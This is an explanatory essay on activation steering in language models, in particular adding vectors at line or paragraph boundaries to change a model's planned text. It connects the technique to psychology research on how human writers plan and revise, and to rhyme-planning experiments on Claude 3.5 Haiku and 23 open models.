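# Changing a language model's writing plan to control its behavior without retraining

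## What steering a language model means and what counts as a writing plan

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it writes by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes internally. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. Most implementations add the vector at every token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads and writes as one unit. An alternative is to add it only where a new line, sentence, paragraph or reasoning step begins. The idea is that a model prepares some of its upcoming text at these places, and that changing this preparation might alter the text more cleanly than adding the vector at every token. To test this, we first need to know what the vector does inside the model and what evidence would show that a model has a plan at all.

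### How a model writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and they write one token at a time. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers: 1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that served in early steering experiments. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time, transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

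h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP)

This running total is called the residual stream. The model's activations are the values in this stream and the other intermediate numbers the model computes. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

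Attention lets the vector at each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Earlier vectors remain available as the text grows, so a change to the residual stream at a newline can affect a word ten tokens later in two ways. The model may use the altered vector directly, through attention, when it produces the later word. Or the altered vector may change only the next word or two, and the model then continues from those words as it would from any others. Much of the argument about plans is over which of these explains the effect.

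### The steering equation

To steer, one picks a layer and, at one or more tokens, replaces the residual stream vector h with

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behavior. The remaining layers then run as usual on h'.

The vector comes from contrasting the model's activations on two inputs. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on the word "weddings" and on a few blank spaces, then subtracted the activations for the spaces from those for the word. They added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the opening "I went up to my friend and said". When they did this at the best layer, more than 90 percent of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

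A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, since the two differ in many ways besides the one of interest. The usual remedy is to average over many examples, which makes v a difference of means:

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic visible, that the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Two cheerful passages give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), whose mean is (4, 3). Two gloomy passages give (0, 1) and (2, 3), whose mean is (1, 2). Then

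v = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1)

If the model's state at some point in a new text is (2, 5), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (2, 5) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 5.5). Steering with α = −1 changes it to (−1, 4) instead.

In this example, the left-hand number completely separates cheerful from gloomy passages. The right-hand number does not, but its average still differs slightly between the two groups, and v includes that difference. If the right-hand number tracked formality, the cheerfulness vector would also make the text a little more formal. With only four examples, the difference may be due to chance, in which case more examples would shrink it. But if the cheerful passages in the sample really are more formal, averaging over more such passages will not remove the difference.

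Papers scale v differently, so their values of α are hard to compare. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference of means by 1.5. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) first rescales v to length one. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering models' reasoning, makes the length of the added vector proportional to the length of h, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as h.

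Steering requires no gradient updates, the repeated small corrections to the weights that make up training, and leaves no new set of weights to store. One can switch the vector off or reverse it between one token and the next. Steering does require access to the activations, so it can't be used on a model that one can reach only by sending text to a company's server. It also requires contrasting examples, and someone has to choose the layer and the strength. Turner and colleagues did this by grid search, trying combinations and keeping the best. Middle layers are a common choice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses layer 40 because half of the network comes after it and can still act on the change.

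The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* mentions that an engineer who adds the same vector at every token can store it as a bias, a constant that some parts of the model add anyway. This doesn't work for an intervention that acts at only some tokens.

### Where to read, where to add, how far to reach

Accounts of steering often conflate the choices of where to read the vector, where to add it, and how far from that point it must have an effect.

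To build a vector for emoji-heavy answers, one can average the activations over answers full of emoji, or take the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for emoji, before any answer exists. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared such sources on three models, with tasks that ranged from speaking style to refusal. Vectors from the end of the prompt succeeded 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for vectors averaged over answers alone. They conclude that the useful signal is found more at the point where the model is about to produce the behavior than where it has just produced it. They added all the vectors in the same way during generation, so the comparison doesn't show where to add them.

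Nothing forces the two places to match. The difference-of-means recipe in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reads at the last token of each example and adds at every token the model generates. Maar and colleagues read and add at the same single position, for instance the newline that ends a line of verse. A small extension of the steering equation, in the notation of *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), covers all such schemes:

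h'_t = h_t + m_t αv

The subscript t numbers the tokens, and m_t is 1 where the steering vector is added and 0 elsewhere. Token-level steering sets m_t to 1 at every generated token, or at individually selected tokens throughout the text. Boundary steering sets it to 1 only at discourse boundaries, where a new line, sentence, paragraph or reasoning step begins. *VERS* is a clear case of boundary steering because it adds its vector only at paragraph breaks in the model's written-out reasoning, starting from the 256th generated token in the smallest model.

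The effect of a given steering strength depends on where the vector is added. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum factor for a Gemma model was 3 with the vector on every token of the prompt and output, and 50 with it on the last prompt token alone. The number of steered tokens cannot fully explain the difference, because the maximum was also 50 with the vector on every output token. Steering the whole prompt seems to be what lowers the maximum. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that, for verb tense, the same vector on the same sample could succeed, do nothing or ruin the text, depending on where it was added.

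Steering tasks also differ in how far ahead the effect must reach. Making the next word gloomy requires a reach of one token, changing the rhyme at the end of a line requires perhaps ten, and changing the format of an answer after a long stretch of reasoning may require hundreds. Token-level steering applies the vector at the token where the change should appear, so the effect has little or no distance to cover. Boundary steering applies it earlier, so the model has to carry the effect forward to that token.

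In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the control they got from steering every token, even over the format of final answers that came after the reasoning. The brief steering may leave a lasting change in the model's internal state, or the words already written may sustain the effect, but they do not decide between these explanations. In one of their examples, the model is steered at a single token and writes "Sorry", which might be enough by itself to make it go on to refuse the request, as it does.

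Boundary steering describes where the vector is added, so it does not by itself imply a change of plan. A plan-level intervention works by changing a representation of text the model has yet to write, and no setting of m_t can establish that this is the mechanism. Suppose a researcher adds a gloomy vector at a paragraph break, the model opens with "Unfortunately", and a gloomy paragraph follows. The opening word could account for all of the gloom. The researcher could test this by starting an unsteered paragraph with "Unfortunately" and checking whether the rest is just as gloomy. A vector added at every token may also change a plan at one of them, but the researcher could not tell this from the schedule.

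### Forward and backward planning

A language model completing the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper". The correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written, so a model that chooses the article to fit the noun must already represent that noun.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test the Qwen-3 models on prompts of this kind and define planning by two causal conditions. In forward planning, an earlier internal representation causes a particular word or idea to appear later than the next token. Here, a representation of "accountant", present at the word "is", would cause "accountant" to appear two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one. Here, it would cause the model to write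 "an" before "accountant".

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form at "Texas" and later cause the model to write "Austin". But the model would very likely have written "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation did not shape the wording that led to "Austin".

Maar and colleagues make nearly the same distinction and add the useful requirement that, for planning to succeed, the words leading up to the planned word must make it more likely. A change in those words is not enough, because steering could alter the middle of a line of verse without making the new rhyme more likely.

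The example also gives a test for steering. Suppose a researcher weakens the representation of "accountant" at the word "is" and strengthens that of "bookkeeper". If the model writes "a bookkeeper", the change affected the article as well as the noun, as a changed plan should. If it writes "an bookkeeper", the intervention forced the noun without changing the model's preparation for it. Even "a bookkeeper" is not conclusive, because the added vector might raise the probability of "a" directly rather than through the planned noun. A researcher has to look inside the model to rule that out.

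### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations, such as whether a statement is true or which word will end the line. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that different probes can also reach the same accuracy along different directions, which makes it harder to choose a direction for steering.

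In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read and what affects a model's answers, using a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the probe's direction into smaller components and deleted some of these from the model's activations. Deleting components that the model's answers were also sensitive to flipped up to 27 percent of its true-or-false answers. Deleting the same number of components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting the same number of random components flipped 1 percent.

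Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, to test what they cause. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with one of its activations taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation was sufficient to cause the shift in that context. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that results hold only for the kind of prompt tested, and that other components sometimes compensate for a disabled one, which hides part of its importance. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether the measured effect would hold once another component changes. In a direct test of this on one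 connection in a well-studied GPT-2 small circuit, the effect moved by a median of only 2.6 percent of its typical size, so the problem can be minor in a given case.

One advantage of patching over steering, as evidence about plans, is that it inserts an activation the model produced on some text. With a large α, the steered activation h + αv may be far from any that ordinary text would produce. An effect there shows that adding αv can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on the direction v.

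A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Researchers interpret each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most, which can reveal concepts nobody thought to probe for. But good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a trial on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, in which one common design explained two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the features. Another design recovered almost all of them, but only 43 percent when some features were much more frequent than others, a condition the paper describes as more realistic. The label "accountant" on a feature is therefore a hypothesis,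 which researchers can test by changing the feature and observing what the model writes.

A transcoder is a related network that takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its features describe what the MLP computes as well as what the activations contain. Researchers can trace which features raise which others and draw a circuit from the prompt to the next token. Hanna and Ameisen used this method to look for representations of planned words. The link strengths are exact only when the model's attention patterns and normalization are held fixed, so the circuit does not explain why the model attended to one earlier token rather than another. This gap matters for a plan held at a newline, because later tokens can reach it only through attention.

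### What "more reliable" means

The claim that steering at boundaries is more reliable than steering at every token covers four quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The size of an effect is how much more often the intended behavior appears with steering than without it. Adding any large vector changes the text somehow, so a random vector of the same length, added at the same tokens, is a better baseline than no vector. *VERS* includes such a control.

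Persistence is how long the effect lasts after the last steered token, measured in tokens, lines or paragraphs. It can't be observed if the steering never stops, so it has to be measured in the text the model writes after steering is switched off.

Consistency is the share of inputs on which steering moves the model in the intended direction, and a good average can hide poor consistency. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved the model toward the intended answers on average with every type of prompt used to build the vectors. Yet it had the opposite effect on between 29 and 43 percent of individual samples, and on about half of the samples in the six least steerable datasets.

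Side effects are any changes in the output other than the intended one, such as wrong answers to unrelated questions, broken grammar, or a drifting topic. A fair comparison tunes each method until the intended behavior appears equally often and then measures the side effects, because every method looks harmless when α is close to zero. Zhu and Zhu come close to this by plotting control of the behavior against accuracy on general tests over a range of strengths. Boundary steering may have fewer side effects because it changes fewer tokens, but it may also need a much larger α to achieve the same effect, since Zhu and Zhu found that a stronger push can partly make up for a shorter span. Comparing methods at the same α would hide this need for a larger α.

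## How human writers plan and revise

For decades, psychologists and writing teachers have studied what people plan before they write, where they stop to think and what they change afterward. Their findings suggest what to look for in a language model if steering at a discourse boundary changes its plan. They also show how easily a reader can conclude from a well-organized text that its writer planned it.

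### Flower and Hayes's model

Linda Flower and John Hayes set out the best-known account of how people plan and revise their writing in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981). They asked people to say aloud whatever they were thinking as they wrote, then studied the transcripts alongside the notes and drafts. In one assignment, people described their jobs for readers of *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls. The think-aloud method came from research on problem solving, and they treated writing as a kind of problem solving too.

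Flower and Hayes divided the writer's work into three processes. Planning covers generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Translating turns the ideas into sentences. Reviewing means evaluating and revising what one has written or planned. A component they call the monitor determines when the writer switches between processes. The processes draw on the writer's long-term memory and on the task environment, which includes the assignment, the audience and the text produced so far.

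In this model, any process can interrupt any other, whereas many earlier accounts put planning, writing and rewriting in a fixed order. A writer may stop halfway through a sentence to plan, and revising a paragraph may involve planning, translating ideas into words and reviewing again.

A writer's goals form a hierarchy. Someone writing for *Seventeen* might want above all to make an unglamorous job sound interesting. Under that might come the goal of opening with a scene from an ordinary day, and under that, finding a first sentence without jargon. Writers build much of this hierarchy as they go, and they sometimes replace a goal at the top because of what they have learned from writing. A change at the bottom may alter only one sentence, but a change near the top can alter everything beneath it, which is also why intervening on a language model's plan is attractive.

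Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, judged several features of the model to be still current, including its separate, interacting processes and the importance of the text produced so far. The evidence behind the model has drawn more criticism. Torrance and Conijn (2023), in *Methods for studying the writing time-course*, point out that much of producing text is fast and implicit. People can report deliberate thinking that lasts ten seconds or more, but not how they retrieved a word or assembled a clause, which takes about a second. Transcripts therefore make writing look more deliberate than it is, and may exaggerate how much writers choose when to plan and review.

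Talking is also an extra task, which may change the writing it is meant to reveal. And people may describe what they believe writers do instead of what they are doing. On the second problem, Levy and Ransdell (1995) point out that writers thinking aloud aren't asked to evaluate their process, so their own theories of writing are less likely to color their reports. That seems fair, but it doesn't address the processes that writers cannot observe in themselves. Think-aloud reports are good evidence of writers' goals but poor evidence of how they form sentences, which may be closer to what a model does when it chooses the words of a single line.

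### Telling and transforming

Flower and Hayes's account fits skilled adults better than it fits children, who write passable essays with little sign of planning. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia explained this with two models of writing, which *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988) describes and tests.

In knowledge telling, the writer takes a cue from the assignment or the text so far, adds a cue from the genre (an opinion essay needs reasons), and searches memory for something that matches. If the result seems appropriate, the writer writes it down and uses it as a source of cues for the next search. On a familiar topic, this can produce a sensible, well-formed text even though the writer has thought only about finding enough to say. A language model without plans would write much like this.

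In knowledge transforming, the writer works out what to believe about the subject while working out how to achieve something with the text, and each problem can change the other. For instance, a writer looking for an example to strengthen an argument might find that it doesn't support the claim, revise the claim, and end up arguing for something else.

In their first experiment, 36 children in grades 4, 6 and 8 and six adults planned aloud an essay on whether children should choose their school subjects. Raters graded the main point of each plan from 1, for a bare answer to the question, to 3, for a distinct idea such as that choice should increase with age. The median time to reach the main point was about 15 seconds for writers graded 1 and more than six minutes for the rest. The researchers also counted how many of six planning moves each writer used, such as checking whether all the ideas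 fit together. Writers graded 1 used an average of 0.17 moves, and those graded 3 used 4.75.

Only four people, all adults, reached the highest level in their plans, so age accounts for much of this contrast. But within grades, writers who used more of the moves also tended to have better main points, with a correlation of 0.49. In 34 of the 42 cases, the main point of the finished essay was at the same level as the one in the plan.

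The second experiment is more relevant to language models. Thirty-two fifth graders and 32 eleventh graders wrote about an occupation that people don't appreciate enough. Later, without looking at their essays, they judged statements of their main point, some of which presented a minor detail as the main point. Eight students in each grade ranked three such statements from best to worst. The eleventh graders' rankings had an average correlation of 0.56 with the correct order, and the fifth graders' had an average correlation of zero. Among students who saw a statement based on a minor detail, 85 percent of the eleventh graders and 20 percent of the fifth graders objected that it was peripheral.

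Bereiter and colleagues conclude that many of the younger children never intended to make a main point. Readers could still find one in their essays, because the most prominent memory tends to come to mind first and bring up related ones. Similarly, when a model writes a well-organized paragraph, the organization might come from a plan or from a series of local choices that each fit what came before.

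### Where writers pause

Researchers can use keystroke recordings to study planning without having to question writers. If writers must do some planning before they can resume typing, their pauses should show where they do it. *Pauses in written composition* (Medimorec and Risko, 2017) reviews earlier work in which pauses of more than two seconds were more likely at sentence and paragraph boundaries than between words.

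Medimorec and Risko recorded 101 university students typing essays of about 500 words. Half told the story of a memorable day and half argued about cellphones in schools. The researchers separately counted pauses of 0.3 to 1 second, 1 to 2 seconds, and more than 2 seconds at each kind of boundary, such as between words or between sentences. After they controlled for typing speed and genre, pause rates between words predicted how common a student's words were, and pause rates between sentences predicted how long the sentences were. This suggests that writers choose words during pauses between words and build sentences during pauses between sentences.

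The study is correlational, and a pause may only mean that a student was tired or distracted. Pause counts are also hard to compare between types of boundary. The software can log several pauses at one boundary, and a paragraph break usually takes more keystrokes than a space between words, so there are more chances to record a pause at a paragraph break.

Sentence boundaries look less important for planning in a reanalysis of adolescents' essays that Torrance and Conijn describe. More than half of the sentences followed a pause averaging about 0.43 seconds, and the pauses before the rest averaged only about 1.2 seconds. For comparison, Medimorec and Risko's students took about 0.18 seconds between keystrokes within a word. Half a second leaves little time for deliberate planning, and Torrance and Conijn infer that writers who move straight on have partly planned the next sentence while typing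 the previous one.

### Outlining and discovery

Ronald Kellogg tested whether planning before writing improves the result. In the first experiment of *Attentional Overload And Writing Performance* (Kellogg, 1988), some writers prepared a written outline and others did not, and some wrote a rough first draft while others aimed for a polished one. Judges gave higher ratings to documents by writers who had prepared an outline. Starting with a rough draft made no difference to quality.

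In a second experiment, writers who outlined only in their heads benefited as much as those who outlined on paper, so the benefit didn't depend on being able to look back at the outline. This matters for models because it shows that people, at least, can organize a text using a plan they never write down.

Kellogg also had the writers report which process they were engaged in and timed their reactions to a signal, assuming that a slow reaction meant the writing was taking more effort. Writers with an outline could concentrate their time on turning ideas into sentences, but that work took no less effort. *Writing Performance*, by Kellogg, reports a similar result from an experiment in which college students wrote letters. Outlining improved the letters but did not make the students more efficient overall.

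One explanation is that an outline settles what to say, leaving only how to say it. Galbraith and Baaijen (2015), in *Conflict in writing*, object that writers often don't know what they have to say until they draft it. They model a writer's knowledge of a topic as a network with fixed connections. A cue produces a burst of text, which then suppresses the parts of the network that produced it, so the same cue produces something different next time. In their account, the later content forms only after the writer has put down the earlier content, rather than being stored in memory as a finished idea.

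In one study, university students wrote an article for a student newspaper, with or without an outline. Outlining improved the articles of students who believed that writing should convey ideas they had already settled, but not those of students who expected their ideas to develop as they wrote. The second group came to understand the topic better, except when they made an outline and also believed that content should come from authorities. The first group did not come to understand it better in any condition.

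The students already held these beliefs before the study, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. Still, the result suggests that outlining could improve a text without improving the writer's understanding of the subject, whereas knowledge transforming links these two benefits.

If Galbraith and Baaijen are right, and if something similar happens in a model, then the model doesn't yet represent part of a paragraph's content at the paragraph break. A steering vector added there couldn't replace that content and could at most change the conditions under which it forms.

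### Changing words and changing meaning

In *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, Sommers (1980) compared twenty first-year university students with twenty experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers classified the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level, from a single word to a theme (the extended statement of one idea).

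The students treated revision as rewording and had no methods for fixing an argument. They noticed repeated words but not repeated ideas. When asked why they hadn't changed more, they typically said something like "I knew something larger was wrong", and added that moving words around wouldn't have helped.

The experienced writers used all four operations at all levels. Most of their changes added or deleted sentences or parts of sentences, so even they did not make most of their revisions at the level of the whole essay. But they said their first aim was to find the shape of the argument, and they left much of the word choice for later drafts.

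In *Analyzing Revision* (1981), Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte classified revisions by whether they change a text's meaning. Surface changes, such as spelling corrections and paraphrases, preserve the meaning. Meaning changes add, remove or alter information, and large ones would also alter a summary of the text. In a story about a missed interview, changing "the bus was late" to "the bus arrived late" is a surface change. Adding that it was raining is a small meaning change, and revealing that the narrator missed the bus on purpose is a large one.

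Faigley and Witte applied the scheme to six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. Changes of meaning made up about 12 percent of the inexperienced students' revisions and 34 percent of the experts'. These writers were revising their own drafts, which may have needed different amounts of work. In *La révision de texte* (1997), Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues avoided that problem by giving 35 secondary school students and eight teachers of French the same four flawed stories. The two groups still revised differently, and not only in how many corrections they made.

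### Four expectations for a language model

If a model plans as people do, it should set or renew its plans mainly at discourse boundaries. A vector added at a newline should change the end of the coming line more than the same vector added at the same strength a few words earlier or later. The keystroke evidence supports only a weak version of this, since people start many sentences without stopping long enough to plan them. A model might likewise prepare a sentence while finishing the one before. Steering at the newline would then come too late to prevent the original plan, and the model could still use that plan in later tokens by attending to the unaltered tokens before the newline.

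A changed plan should alter a text's organization and content as well as its wording. Faigley and Witte's criterion can be applied directly by comparing summaries of the steered and unsteered texts. If a vector makes a story's adjectives gloomier but leaves the same events in the same order, it has made a surface change. A different summary would not prove that the plan changed, because an altered opening word could account for the difference. Summaries are too coarse for a line of verse, where one can instead check whether the model plans backward from the new rhyme.

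Text already on the page should pull later text back toward its original course, because knowledge telling takes its cues from that text. Sommers argues that students who commit early to a thesis statement find it harder to change direction, and James (1987) describes existing text as so salient that it can keep student writers from thinking of alternatives. A vector should therefore have less effect at the fifth paragraph break of a consistent article than at the first, and the effect should weaken after the steering stops. But the steered sentences also become part of the existing text, and after a few of them, they should help keep the model on its new course. The pull toward the original course should be strongest just after the intervention, so an effect that survives the first few sentences may last.

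Finally, a writer who monitors the text may undo a change that someone else has imposed. In Flower and Hayes's terms, reviewing can expose a mismatch between the text and the writer's goals, which the writer then repairs. Some models correct themselves under steering, and whether they do could help show what the steering vector changed. If it changed only the words, they should conflict with the model's original goal, which is still in place. If it changed the goal, there is less conflict, although the model may still return to the original assignment because the prompt states it. A repair would probably appear as a sudden break, perhaps with an explicit correction, whereas the influence of earlier text would make the writing drift back gradually.

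### Where the analogy may fail

People can delete or reorder what they have written, but a model can't do this to tokens it has emitted unless it drafts the text again, for instance from an outline it has written. Within a single draft, it can use only addition, one of the four operations that Sommers counted. In this respect its writing is closer to speech. Sommers quotes the critic Roland Barthes, who describes speech as irreversible. A speaker can take back a word only by saying more, so "to cross out here is to add". A model corrects itself in the same way when it writes "actually, that is wrong".

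The model can't revise its earlier plans either, because later text doesn't change the activations it computed at an earlier newline. It can form a new plan at a later token and use that instead, but the old plan remains available, whereas a person may forget a goal after abandoning it.

A model also has no equivalent of a pause, because a newline passes through the same number of layers as a comma. It can take longer only by writing more tokens, as it does when it reasons in writing. Researchers therefore can't use timing to tell whether a model plans at newlines, and have to examine what its activations there contain and cause.

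Models also learn largely from finished texts, and Torrance and Conijn note that the order of a finished text seldom matches the order in which its writer produced it. A journalist may write the opening of an article last. A model has to write the opening first, so it may have to plan further ahead than the journalist did to write it well. The places where people plan may therefore be a poor guide to how far ahead a model plans.

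However, a model is easier to experiment on than a human writer. A psychologist who wants to change a writer's plan has to change the instructions or the materials, then infer the effect on the writer's thinking from the writer's comments or timing. With a model, a researcher can keep the prompt fixed, alter the activations at a single token and compare what the model writes next with and without the change.

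## Changing a planned rhyme before the line is written

The first line of a couplet determines which sound the second line should end on, several words before the model reaches that ending. Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because a researcher knows where a plan might form and can score the result with a rhyming dictionary. The best-known experiment appears in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from October 2024. When prompted for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

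### From "rabbit" to "habit" and "green"

A model could write the rhyming line without a plan by choosing sensible words until it reaches the last word, then picking one that fits both the meaning and the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues expected this and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), set out to show that the model did not plan.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. They then traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had promoted it. Much of the influence passed through the newline after the first line. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. These then activated features at the end of the second line that promote the output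 "rabbit". This trace describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself.

The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its natural value. They also injected "green", using a feature that had played the same role in another poem. At first they measured only how these changes affected the probability of the line's last word. They tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" at one token at a time, and this worked only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could have little effect. Injecting "green" could have had an effect at any token, so its failure elsewhere is more informative.

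The same "rabbit" features at the newline also led the model to write "like", three words before the rhyme, by promoting features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing them removed the comparison. When the model rewrote the whole line under this intervention, it could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", with a different ending and different words leading to it. This is backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. Injecting "green" gave a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The researchers sampled 500 lines for each intervention to estimate how often each ending appeared.

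### Twenty-five more poems

Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned rhyme in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70 percent of cases. Without the injection, the rate must be close to zero, since few poems on subjects such as moonlight or bookshelves have a line ending in "rabbit".

The published examples vary in how well the line sets up its last word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" lead naturally to "green". After a first line about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost nothing prepares the reader for "green". One couplet listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word.

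The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70 percent figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because injecting a word tests whether the model can use a plan it is given, not whether it would have made one itself.

In their written account of the poems, Lindsey and colleagues also don't give the steering strength. They refer readers to a companion paper for how they chose their strengths. Elsewhere in the same study, they needed six times the features' usual activation to change a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym. If the poems needed similar strength, the result shows that the newline can control the ending, but is weaker evidence of how much control it has when the model writes undisturbed.

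The carrot poem is also a selected example. The researchers estimate that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they use their examples to show that a mechanism exists, not to measure how common it is. Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders have had to look for the mechanism in other models. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) found that the same intervention at the newline does nothing in two small models.

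### The same idea in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted evidence from more models and more poems. Maar objects on his project's page at Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that Anthropic had offered only one piece of evidence from one prompt. The detailed analysis does rest on one couplet, but the objection is a little unfair given the 25 further poems. His team also wanted a cheaper method. Training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor, whereas the computing for their whole project cost about $600 to $800.

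The experiments covered 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

For the poems, the researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and arranged them in 20 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, and the researchers used 85 to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from the "-ee" family to the "-ight" family, they used the difference between the model's mean activations at the end of the 85 lines in each family. They multiplied this difference by a factor slightly above 1, which gave more consistent results, perhaps by making up for errors in the estimated direction.

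They then added the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model wrote the second line 50 times for each test line without further intervention, which gave 1,000 couplets per pair.

Maar and colleagues measure success by comparing how often the steered model's second line ends in the target rhyme family with how often the unsteered model's second line rhymes with the first. A model that rhymes only half the time is unlikely to hit a new rhyme more often than that, so matching the unsteered rate is a strong result. They chart the rates without stating the percentages and describe them as comparable, except for the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering and for which the steered rate was substantially lower. The researchers used the layer and token where steering worked best for each model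 and pair, so the rates are for a tuned intervention.

The one exact count reported is for a variant that built the steering vector from sparse autoencoder features. After a first line ending in "weep", Gemma 2 9B, steered at the newline, ended its second line with an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

### From "wing" to "light"

In one example, steering changes the second line from its third word onward. The first line is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it continues "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

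At that point the model must choose between "where" and "bathed". Maar and colleagues compared the two words' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Without steering, the logit for "bathed" was 14.5 below that for "where". With a vector added at the newline, it was 3.39 above, a change of 17.89.

To find out how the change reached this word, they ran the model without steering but replaced the output of two attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, with their output from the steered run. The score for "bathed" was now 2.06 above that for "where". The two heads had therefore recovered

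(2.06 + 14.5) / (3.39 + 14.5) = 16.56 / 17.89 ≈ 93 percent

of the effect. Across the four couplets they analyzed, the figure ranged from 59 to 93 percent. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but not to other tokens.

The words up to "above" are identical in the two runs, so changes in earlier words cannot explain the effect. In this model, information at the end of the first line acts directly on the middle of the second. The heads attend to the same place throughout the line, but they make a significant difference only at certain tokens, usually near the end.

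### The regeneration test

Steering might change only the last word of a line and leave the rest as it would have been. Maar and colleagues tested for this by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model supply that word again. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the model's second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", so the model was given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still chooses a rhyme for "brick" more often than chance, without the first line, the earlier words in the second line must make that rhyme more likely.

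They estimated chance from how often the nine other rhyme families turned up. Every model did better than chance, which is evidence of backward planning even without steering. For steered lines, they counted how often the new last word belonged to the target family. This rate was close to the rate at which new last words in unsteered lines matched those lines' own rhyme families. Steering had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. For example, someone who has never seen the first line could easily guess "light" after "Soaring above bathed in a golden".

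The test can't show why the model wrote "golden". Lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" probably share some imagery, so a vector averaged over them could introduce that imagery along with the rhyme sound.

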